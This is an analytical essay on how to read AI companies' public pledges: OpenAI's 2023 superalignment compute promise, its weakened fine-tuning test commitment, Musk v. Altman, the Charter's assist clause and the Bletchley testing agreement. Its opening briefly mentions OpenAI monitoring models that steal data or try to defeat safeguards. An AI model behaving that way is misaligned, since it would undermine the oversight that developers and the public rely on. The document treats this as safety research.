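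OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that the company's new system for monitoring models during training and testing added "roughly 20%" to the cost of the computing it monitored. This figure is unrelated to the pledge. It is measured against the monitored work only, and OpenAI did not mention the 2023 announcement. The monitoring is designed to catch existing models doing things like stealing data or trying to defeat safeguards. OpenAI could count it as a safety effort under Altman's description of the pledge, but under the original wording, it would have to show that the monitoring was also helping to solve the problem of aligning much smarter systems.

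### What the pledge meant

The documents support a fairly definite reading of the 2023 pledge on most points.

- Any team at OpenAI could use the compute. The body of the post and Leike's answer to Wiblin leave little room for the view that it belonged to the Superalignment team, though readers had good reason to expect that team to get a substantial part.
- The work had to serve the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. General safety work on current products did not count, and OpenAI's 2024 statements to the contrary are a reinterpretation that the launch evidence contradicts. Research on current models could count if it was aimed at the later problem.
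- The amount was 20 percent of what OpenAI had in July 2023 plus what it had on order. It was not 20 percent of the company's compute in each later year. Whether OpenAI owed a fifth of the machines for four years or a fixed quantity of computing is unclear, and the public documents may never settle it.
- OpenAI had until July 2027 to provide all of it. The four-year period is explicit. The duty to make compute available earlier, when researchers could use it, is an inference from the present tense of the announcement and from Leike's explanation of why the promise mattered, so it is less certain than the rest.

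## Accounts by former employees

The public documents leave part of OpenAI's compute pledge unclear, especially how to count the 20 percent and how soon researchers could use it. Former employees might know, but they tend to discuss several issues at once, and these support different conclusions.

A researcher who asked for more chips and didn't get them knows something about what OpenAI delivered. That is evidence of whether the company kept its pledge, but only indirect evidence of what the pledge meant. What managers told staff about the pledge shows how people inside the company understood it. Only the authors know at first hand what they intended, so a colleague who describes their intentions is either repeating what an author said or guessing.

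Even people who worked at a company may not know what it promised. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes a former OpenAI employee who wrote to the newsletter, "I could never really tell what we had promised." The employee said that OpenAI siloed details of its safety procedures, even from its own staff.

### What the Superalignment team received

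In May 2024, Kahn's half a dozen sources explained the shortage. OpenAI gave each team a compute budget and revised it every quarter, and Superalignment's budget was far below the promised share. Between revisions, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. The sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team of about 25 still published some research, but one source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

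These refusals matter more than the size of the budget. The pledge allowed OpenAI to spend a low share in the first year, but rejecting sound requests while most of the compute was unspent is hard to reconcile with the pledge. It is less certain that the requests were sound, since only people sympathetic to the team have described them. Kahn also did not report how often OpenAI refused other teams' flex requests. If chips were so scarce that it refused nearly everyone, the refusals are weaker evidence that it was neglecting this team in particular.

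The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began, though nobody disputed that there was one. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The timing matters for judging OpenAI's intentions, because the company may never have set any compute aside if the team was short from the first week. If the shortage followed the fight over Altman, OpenAI could have meant what it said in July and lost interest by December.

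Leike's resignation posts fit the later date somewhat better. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for "the past few months", and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". But he also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. In the posts the two articles quote, he did not mention the 20 percent or accuse the company of breaking a pledge. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described their approach to safety, which put more weight on testing models under development. Kahn's account of their reply contains nothing about compute.

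### The 1 to 2 percent figure

In April 2026, The New Yorker published the first numbers on the team's resources. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote, in passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put them at between 1 and 2 percent of "the company's compute". A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

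Tech Brew summarized the article by comparing the pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power with the 1 or 2 percent the team got, but the two figures may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had or had ordered in July 2023. The 1 or 2 percent was a share of "the company's compute," which could mean that same total or everything OpenAI was running in the spring of 2024, when it had far more. The phrase could also include the machines that answer ChatGPT users or only the ones used for research.

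By a rough estimate from OpenAI's published capacity figures, two percent of its 2023 capacity would be about a tenth of the least the pledge could mean if it promised a fifth of OpenAI's machines. Two percent of its 2024 capacity would be about three tenths. On either assumption, the team was using much less than a fifth of the July 2023 machines, so the two percent figure supports Kahn's sources on that point. But it doesn't show that OpenAI delivered a tenth or a twentieth of what it had promised, as a reader would naturally conclude from the two percentages.

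Kahn compared the team's share with the right total, OpenAI's "secured compute as of July 2023", but gave no figure for the share. The New Yorker gave a figure, but not clearly of what total. Both articles covered only the compute that one team received, and OpenAI has never published a figure for all the work that counted toward the pledge.

By contrast, one commenter in an online discussion of the launch of AI Lab Watch recalled hearing OpenAI employees complain that Superalignment had too much compute and their own teams too little. The commenter added that Superalignment members talked about their compute as a real strategic asset and wanted to be ready to use it for automated safety research.

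This is hearsay from someone who did not claim to have worked at OpenAI, so it deserves less weight than the accounts of people who knew the team's budget. It may not contradict those accounts, since twenty-five people can have more compute per person than their colleagues and still use a small part of the company's total. The remark about automated research is more useful because it suggests that team members saw the compute partly as a reserve for later. Leike had publicly described the same plan in 2023.

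### What OpenAI told the team

Only one of Kahn's sources discussed how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20 percent. This person said that there was never a clear method and that the team did not know which of several schedules applied. OpenAI might provide 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year (a quarter as much computing in total), or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

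The last schedule happens to contain the same percentages that The New Yorker reported two years later. If both sets of figures refer to the same total, the team's budget does not indicate whether OpenAI planned to keep its promise at the end or had no plan to keep it.

The source's account that the team was never told of a method is believable, although executives could have kept one to themselves. Leike co-wrote the pledge and co-led the team, and he had little reason to hide a formula from his own researchers. In his 2023 interviews, he explained what "secured" covered but did not say how much compute would arrive each year. This suggests that further interviews will not recover a yearly schedule.

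### What the leaders intended

The New Yorker reported that Leike complained about the compute to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, a senior executive understood the pledge to require much more compute than the team was getting, since calling it unrealistic would otherwise make no sense. If Murati had thought OpenAI could wait until 2027, or count the safety training of ChatGPT toward the total, she could more easily have told Leike that.

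Murati's reported remark is a magazine's paraphrase of a private conversation at least two years old, and her exact words could matter a great deal. "We can't do this now" and "we could never have done this" are easy to confuse in memory. The remark also conflicts with what Leike said in 2023, that OpenAI had avoided a much larger number so that people would believe it could deliver. Both may have been sincere, in which case OpenAI had no single intention about the amount, and the published words are a better guide than either account.

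Leike told The New Yorker, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." "It" could mean the new team or the compute, and he was describing an effect that OpenAI may not have intended. Still, if the announcement persuaded safety researchers to stay, they were part of the pledge's audience and gave something in return for it, so their understanding of it counts for more than a casual reader's.

### Steven Adler and the fine-tuned models

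Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a complaint that depends much less on inside knowledge. It concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialized examples. Fine-tuning may make a model that is mediocre at planning a cyberattack much better at it, so a test of the ordinary version can underestimate the danger.

OpenAI discussed fine-tuning in its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). One passage refers to "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements", wording that might allow OpenAI to use clever prompts instead of fine-tuning. In a later, stricter passage, OpenAI wrote that it would run its evaluations not only on base models "but also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. It would repeat them whenever the effective compute behind a model had more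 than doubled, among other occasions. The plain meaning is that OpenAI would build and test specially trained versions of its major new models. It is unclear how much fine-tuning OpenAI had committed to for minor updates.

In early 2025, Adler praised OpenAI in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* as the only company to have made this commitment, but found little evidence that it was following through. His years at OpenAI may have helped him know where to look, but he based this finding on public reports, so readers could check it without trusting his memory or motives.

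That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuned result for the earlier GPT-4o and none for newer models. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for procedures like fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. That was a fair answer about the industry, but Adler's complaint was that OpenAI had set a requirement for itself, and OpenAI did not offer another reading of the 2023 text in its reply.

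Days later, on April 15, OpenAI replaced the text. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that testers should match their methods to the access an attacker would have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". (Anyone who has a model's weights, or parameters, can fine-tune it.) Adler objected on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Adler was happy overall to see the framework updated. *OpenAI says it could 'adjust' AI model safeguards* (2025), a reposted news story, quotes him as saying that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, and that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. He still wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off.

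The two articles simplified the change in opposite directions, and either summary would have misled readers about Adler's point. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, but OpenAI had kept those tests as the example for models with released weights. The other article said OpenAI would now test only models whose weights it planned to release, which would exempt nearly all its products from testing.

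The documents support his point. OpenAI amended a general promise by attaching a condition to it. In the change log, it described the new passage as "more detail" on its approach, "making clear" that it would consider a range of techniques, but did not tell readers that a firm promise of fine-tuned tests had become conditional.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for the new rule. Users who can reach a model only through a chat window can't retrain it, and the company was releasing models more often, which made slow, specialized tests harder to fit in. It also said that letting users fine-tune a model could require a new assessment. But in 2023 OpenAI said it tested the worst case partly to decide how strongly to protect a model from theft, and a thief who gets the weights can fine-tune them whether or not OpenAI meant to release them.

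The condition did have some effect. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to test whether an attacker could raise it to a "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations within limits set by OpenAI, one of which was that each recommendation had to be feasible within 14 business days.

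After the revision, an OpenAI spokesperson answered a question about shorter testing times by referring Obsolete to the new framework. The spokesperson said the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that reports of reduced testing weren't "very fair". Neither that reply nor Heidecke's explains why the fine-tuning promise changed.

A comment on Adler's post by a reader named Daniel is closer to ordinary insider testimony. Daniel recalled warning colleagues in 2022, when his team was helping to start work on dangerous-capability tests, that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. He wrote that everyone had agreed they would "get there eventually". His account helps explain why fine-tuning appeared in a framework at all, but it can't show what OpenAI meant by a sentence it published more than a year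 later.

### Exit agreements and other pressures

Former employees took a risk by talking to reporters in May 2024. OpenAI required departing staff to sign a separation agreement that barred them from criticizing the company or even acknowledging the ban. By Kahn's account, they could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused to sign or broke the agreement. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the equity provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. CNBC reported later that week that OpenAI had released most former employees from the ban.

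These terms make the silence of other former staff hard to interpret. Someone who said nothing in 2024 may have thought the accusations were false, or may have feared losing OpenAI shares that made up much of their savings. The terms also explain why Kahn's sources wanted anonymity. People who risk money to speak usually believe what they are saying, but readers cannot check how close an anonymous source was to the decisions. They also cannot check whether any of The New Yorker's four people in 2026 were among Fortune's six in 2024, so the two groups cannot be assumed to be ten different people.

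Former employees who give such accounts have limited legal protection. Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who work on the gravest safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's AI law. These employees must report to the authorities or through certain internal channels. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which also cover former workers, extend to reports of breaches of its AI Act. A federal securities rule stops American companies from using confidentiality agreements to block reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets any employee raise concerns internally about violations of the framework. None of these generally protects someone who tells a journalist what a voluntary pledge was supposed to mean.

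Resentment and money can also affect what people say. The Superalignment researchers had lost their team, and some of the team's allies had lost a fight over who ran the company. Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, soon after he resigned, which gives him a reason to make the pledge sound large and its neglect serious. His 2023 interviews predate that move, so they deserve more weight than his 2026 remark where the two overlap. Murati later founded a competing company. Other former employees still own OpenAI shares, which gives them a reason to protect its reputation. Testimony under oath, as in Musk v. Altman, adds a penalty for lying but does not remove these interests.

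Shared recollection is harder to detect. The members of a small team hear the same complaints from the same managers, and after a public breakup they talk to one another. Six people who say that OpenAI refused the team's requests may include two who saw the refusals and four who heard about them from colleagues. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologists Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people different videos of what they believed was the same event. Among those who then discussed it, 71 percent later reported at least one detail that they could only have learned from their partner. Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortage began, which is reassuring because people repeating an agreed story would probably have given the same date.

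### Memory for conversations

Even an honest witness with no stake in the matter may misremember what someone said. In the best-known study, from 1981, the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony of John Dean, President Richard Nixon's former lawyer, with White House tapes. Dean had told the Senate in June 1973 about dozens of conversations on the Watergate cover-up, in so much detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. The public did not yet know that Nixon had been recording his meetings.

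Neisser examined two of the conversations. He found that hardly a word of Dean's account of the September 15, 1972 meeting matched the tape. Dean remembered Nixon greeting him with praise and saying that an aide had kept the president informed, but Nixon had not opened the meeting that way. Dean recalled the March 21, 1973 meeting more accurately, especially the warning he had prepared in advance. His mistakes tended to exaggerate his own role in events.

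Yet Dean was right about the most important point, that Nixon knew about the cover-up and approved of it. Neisser concluded that Dean had often combined many similar conversations into one memory, which was accurate about the general pattern but wrong about the particular occasion.

The finding about Dean suggests which parts of the OpenAI accounts to trust, although he was only one witness and was under extraordinary pressure. "Our requests kept getting turned down" describes a pattern that people experienced for months, and people remember patterns fairly well. Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic comes from a single conversation, so it is probably less reliable. Daniel's account of what "everyone" said in 2022 is probably right about the general mood, though they are unlikely to have all used those words.

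Disputes about pledges often depend on exact words, which people tend to remember poorly. A manager who said "20 percent a year" promised four times as much as one who said "20 percent over four years," but a listener who had no reason to care about the difference at the time could easily remember the wrong phrase. An interviewer should therefore ask former employees for what they wrote down at the time, such as a message sent to a colleague the same day, a budget request that cites the pledge, or notes from the meeting where a manager explained it.

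## Drafting records and internal documents

Drafts and emails from when a pledge was written don't rely on people's memories, and they can show which wordings the drafters rejected. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, first promised tests before "any outside use" of a model, then changed this to "release" after its sales staff complained that the tests would delay private trials. The drafters clearly did not mean to cover those trials. Without the complaint, the change would be much weaker evidence, because people also cut words they consider redundant.

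A comment in the margin can show that the authors noticed an ambiguity and left it in. If Larkfield's lawyer asked whether "independent" ruled out paid consultants, and a manager answered "let's keep it loose", the company can hardly claim later that the word had one obvious meaning. Internal papers can also show whether the authors expected the pledge to bind them. A finance team that sets money aside for a promise is treating it as an obligation. A press officer who files it under "messaging" probably doesn't consider it binding.

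Drafting records and internal documents are evidence of what the authors intended, not of the pledge's public meaning, because outsiders never saw them. But a private paper by a member of the pledge's audience, such as a minister or a business partner, is evidence of public meaning because it shows how an informed reader understood the pledge.

### How internal papers become public

In an American civil lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath in sessions called depositions. If one party quotes half a sentence, the other can supply the rest. Filings can also reveal other companies' documents. GeekWire reported that those in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI included a 2016 Microsoft slide deck with the terms of OpenAI's computing contract with Amazon. The parties still choose what to file and can black out parts of it. OpenAI's public copy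 of one motion has blanks where the company discussed its early fundraising.

Whoever leaks documents chooses what to show, and outsiders usually can't see the surrounding pages. The 1 to 2 percent figure for Superalignment's compute comes from The New Yorker's April 2026 article on Altman. The article drew on secret memos that Sutskever sent to board members in 2023 and on notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he cofounded Anthropic.

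People can use freedom-of-information laws to ask the British government, which hosted the Seoul summit jointly with South Korea, for its papers on the Seoul commitments. Early drafts, or companies' comments on them, might show whether anybody proposed a definition of "deploy" and who objected. British officials can refuse requests on several grounds, including that releasing the papers would harm international relations or commercial interests. Papers on the White House commitments are harder to get because the American law does not cover the president's closest staff, and President Biden's records do not open to requests until January 2030, five years after he left office. Any copies at a department such as Commerce could come out sooner.

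The European Commission published three drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the first draft, the experts who wrote the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks of advanced models. The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess, and discrimination is not one of them. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, but a critic who says the code always requires them to assess discrimination would have to explain why the drafters took it off the list. Unlike private emails, these drafts are also evidence of the code's public meaning, because anyone could compare them before the companies signed.

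### The promise alleged in Musk v. Altman

Musk v. Altman, which a federal jury in Oakland heard in April and May 2026, is the fullest example of private papers in a dispute over an AI developer's promise. Musk cofounded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, left its board in February 2018 and sued in August 2024. He said he had donated about $38 million on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, meaning that others could freely use its technology.

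Musk had no written contract containing these terms. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given so much without one, his lawyer answered that the relationship had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation was more guarded than the alleged promise. In the certificate, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in a motion to end the case before trial, the company wrote that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" left it a good deal of discretion. In April 2020, OpenAI amended the certificate and replaced "open source" with "distribute".

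The founders' early papers give Musk firmer support. The judge's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw, quotes a founding plan under which the technology "would be owned by the foundation". After OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed to the subsidiary. The plan helps show what the founders had in mind when they chose to form a nonprofit, although a plan they discussed among themselves is not a public promise.

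Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, and Musk gave up the claim of an implied one in October 2025. His main remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. A donor can create such a trust by giving money for a specific charitable purpose, but not by giving it for a charity's general purposes. The court therefore had to ask what terms came with Musk's money, rather than the broader question of what OpenAI had promised the public.

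OpenAI had good evidence that Musk's donations came with no conditions. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any conditions, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The accounts are some evidence because OpenAI had to report restricted gifts, though it prepared the filings itself. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk also had enough evidence to take the question to trial.

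By the end of the trial, the alleged promise had become looser. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Musk had always meant to support either a nonprofit or a nonprofit that controlled any for-profit arm. On that reading, OpenAI could create a for-profit subsidiary but not let it take over. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit still controls the business. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported Molo's objection that this control was only nominal and that the nonprofit had hired its first employees a month before the trial. The two sides were now arguing about the degree of the nonprofit's control, and a phrase like "remain a nonprofit" is vague about how much is required.

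### The emails and journal of 2017

Most of the disputed papers date from 2017, so they are not drafts of the founding promise. By then the founders had realized that OpenAI needed more money than donors were likely to give, and were arguing about what it should become. Musk's lawyers quoted short extracts from the papers, and OpenAI published longer ones with its own commentary in *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

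| Document | Musk's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of a September call in which Musk spoke of an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" | He insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic | He was planning a for-profit company alongside the nonprofit |
| Altman's email of September 21: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" | A false assurance, which helped persuade him to keep donating | Not a false statement of fact, and too late to have prompted most of his donations |
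| Greg Brockman's journal, November 6: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | Brockman was hiding a plan to make OpenAI a for-profit | Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might not keep |

The longer extract from the call badly weakens Musk's reading. In it, Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", suggested two forms of for-profit company, and added that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". It is hard to believe that a man who had made permanent nonprofit status a condition of his gifts would plan this transition so readily, although founders can agree to change a term they had all accepted. Gonzalez Rogers used the short version in her ruling, but at that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk.

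Musk also said on the call that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Brockman, OpenAI's president, told him the following January that the moral high ground was the organization's "biggest tool". Both evidently believed that outsiders cared about OpenAI's nonprofit status and might object if it changed.

The talks about a for-profit company soon failed. On September 20, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman sent word that he would "like to continue" with it, but these were statements of preference rather than commitments. It is also unclear what Musk wanted them to commit to. By OpenAI's account, his terms that October included two more board seats for himself and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time.

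Still, people who answer an ultimatum with enthusiasm usually know that their answer will reassure the other person. An old rule holds a promisor to the meaning he believed the other side had understood. Under that rule, what Altman thought Musk took from his reply would matter. Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" in 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. But she considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

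Brockman's journal entry is the closest thing in the case to a drafting record. He rejected saying that he and Sutskever were "committed" to the nonprofit, because that would have been "a lie" if OpenAI became a for-profit three months later. He then tried "statement must be, right now we have these concerns". OpenAI's reading of this passage is better, since Brockman was looking for something true to say. The entry also supports his testimony that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, as reported in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu Yuan, 2026).

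Other lines in the same entry are much worse for the company. Brockman expected a "very nasty fight" if OpenAI became a for-profit, and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". These lines suggest that Brockman knew Musk was relying on an impression that was no longer accurate, though they don't show that anyone had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit.

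An email from outside OpenAI reveals more about the pledge's public meaning. In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wondered in the email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was only one reader, but he was well informed and had no stake in a lawsuit that was still six years away. His reaction suggests that a closed, commercial OpenAI already seemed contrary to its founding purpose, even if the certificate did not forbid one.

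### What the verdict settled

Shortly before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims to "streamline the case", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). Brockman's journal mattered most to those claims, because they depended on whether Brockman and Altman had given assurances they did not mean. The jurors still heard about the journal, but they no longer had to decide whether the assurances were sincere.

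No single document proved either side's case. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" in the first two weeks of testimony, and quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying the trial depended on whom the jurors believed.

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the jurors found the time limits barred both the trust claim and a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. As the verdict form instructed, they then skipped every question about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

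According to Michigan Public, the jurors found that Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued, which means before August 2021. Plenty of evidence supported that finding. Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk publicly described OpenAI's exclusive license to Microsoft as "the opposite of open".

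The jury's finding on timing fits every reading of the founding promise. Musk may have waited too long to enforce a promise, or there may have been nothing to enforce. Both sides claimed more than the jury decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was "WHEN they did it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He said he would appeal, but an appeals court could also decide the case on timing alone.

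Without a ruling, readers have to rely on the documents. In the certificate, OpenAI promised to work for the public benefit and not for private gain, and to open its technology when it judged that appropriate. The certificate did not rule out a for-profit subsidiary, and the 2017 notes make it unlikely that all the founders thought they had ruled one out. It is less clear whether the subsidiary could become the main part of the organization. The founders' plan for the foundation to own the technology suggests that they did not expect this, and Scott's email suggests that an informed outsider didn't either, but neither document sets a limit on the subsidiary's role.

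### The Charter's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

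The word "commit" is firm, but OpenAI left itself to judge which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to building AGI. Private records could show what the authors thought would meet those conditions, but the ones that have surfaced concern the terms of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes The New Yorker's account of the negotiations, in which Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the "merge-and-assist" clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it to Altman. According to the magazine, Altman does not remember this.

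The published clause does not mention merging, so Tech Brew's summary of the episode as a veto over "any such merger kicking in" makes the conflict with the Charter sound more complete than it is. OpenAI could stop training competing models and lend its researchers to the other project while remaining a separate company, and a veto over mergers alone would not prevent that. Elsewhere in the Charter, in a passage quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others" in building safe AGI, which also suggests a commitment to help in general. Amodei's remark that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed" is therefore too strong if it refers to the public text.

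The account is better evidence of how people inside OpenAI understood the clause. Amodei evidently expected the clause to include joining forces with the rival, and he put it ahead of every other demand. He has a stake in the story because he now runs OpenAI's closest competitor. But his notes are better evidence than his later recollections, and the contract could show whether the provision existed and what it covered.

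If the veto existed as he described it, OpenAI had made one way of keeping its Charter promise depend on Microsoft's consent, without changing the Charter. According to FindLaw's copy of the January ruling, OpenAI assured Microsoft in the 2019 agreements that the deal would not breach any obligation to a third party. That assurance could be accurate even if the veto undercut the Charter, because OpenAI had not made the Charter promise to any particular third party.

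## Government announcements and the Bletchley testing agreement

The papers in Musk v. Altman became public through a lawsuit, but when a company makes a promise to a prime minister in a closed session, outsiders usually have only the government's official summary of the meeting. This was true of the testing agreement from the Bletchley summit of November 2023, which critics later accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of breaking. Nobody could point to a document in which any of the three had promised to let UK AISI, the British testing institute, examine its models before release.

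### Who writes a readout

Officials of the host country usually write the record of a summit, and Britain both hosted and chaired the one at Bletchley. The UK government said it was publishing its summaries of the first day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document". Although a chair is supposed to report what the meeting thought, one government still chooses the wording.

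The press release from the last day shows how a host can overstate its success. In it, the UK government announced that leading AI companies and nations had backed its new institute. Further down, under "Country support", it printed a message from the German government, which was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute and looked forward to "exploring possibilities of cooperation". The message expresses polite interest, which is less than a reader would expect from "backed".

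A readout can also understate what participants said. If it names them, they all have to accept its wording. A company that would object to "promised" may accept "recognised the importance", and drafters with a few hours left may choose the weaker wording to avoid losing a name. So a company could have told the prime minister more than it was willing to have published in a statement that also named its competitors and the European Union.

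### Four British accounts

Four official texts describe what the companies agreed to. Three date from November 2: the chair's statement on safety testing, the press release, and the closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023). The fourth is a written ministerial statement of November 9, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Paul Scully, the technology minister, wrote it and is named in the House of Lords version, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (Scully, 2023).

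| Text | Who agreed | Verb | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's statement | Leaders of eleven governments and ten companies | "recognised the importance" | Bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing |
| Press release | "Countries and companies developing frontier AI" | "agreed" | "a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing" |
| Speech, first passage | "like-minded governments and AI companies" | "reached a landmark agreement" | Working together to test new models before release |
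| Speech, second passage | "the companies here today" | Sunak welcomed their "agreement" | "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models" |
| Ministerial statement, first passage | Participating companies | "agreed that they would support" | "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models |
| Ministerial statement, second passage | "companies in attendance" | The UK "welcomed commitments" | Working with UK AISI "to allow for pre-deployment testing" |

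The chair's statement has the weakest verb, and its details support the critics less than its reputation suggests. The UK government wrote that developers have a responsibility to test their own models. Governments would ensure that models "developed within their countries" underwent outside evaluations before and after deployment, and would plan to share the results with other countries where the models would be used. Under that arrangement, the United States would oversee tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Britain would receive the results. The statement left each government free to protect its own citizens, so it did not rule out British tests of American models, but it did not require any company to submit to them.

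Sunak and Scully each described two undertakings, which later accounts tended to merge. The first was the joint agreement among governments and companies that models should be tested. Sunak said it was "based around a series of principles", which fits the chair's statement well. The second, which appears only in British texts, was an undertaking to Britain about access for its own institute. If the companies gave it, they may have done so in private conversations that the joint statement was never meant to record.

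Four texts issued by one government in eight days are also closer to one source than to four. The ministerial statement shares whole sentences with the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), including the one that welcomes the companies' commitments, so that sentence's appearance in both is not independent confirmation. In the Chair's Summary, the government also wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. It referred readers to the chair's statement for the plan itself, but in that statement the companies had only recognised the importance of collaborating. Even on the landing page for that statement, the government wrote that those present "have agreed to collaborate".

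The four texts directly quote only two company leaders, both at the end of the press release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was "excited to see the UK launch the AI Safety Institute". Dario Amodei also welcomed it and looked forward to "partnering closely", but neither leader mentioned giving the institute a model.

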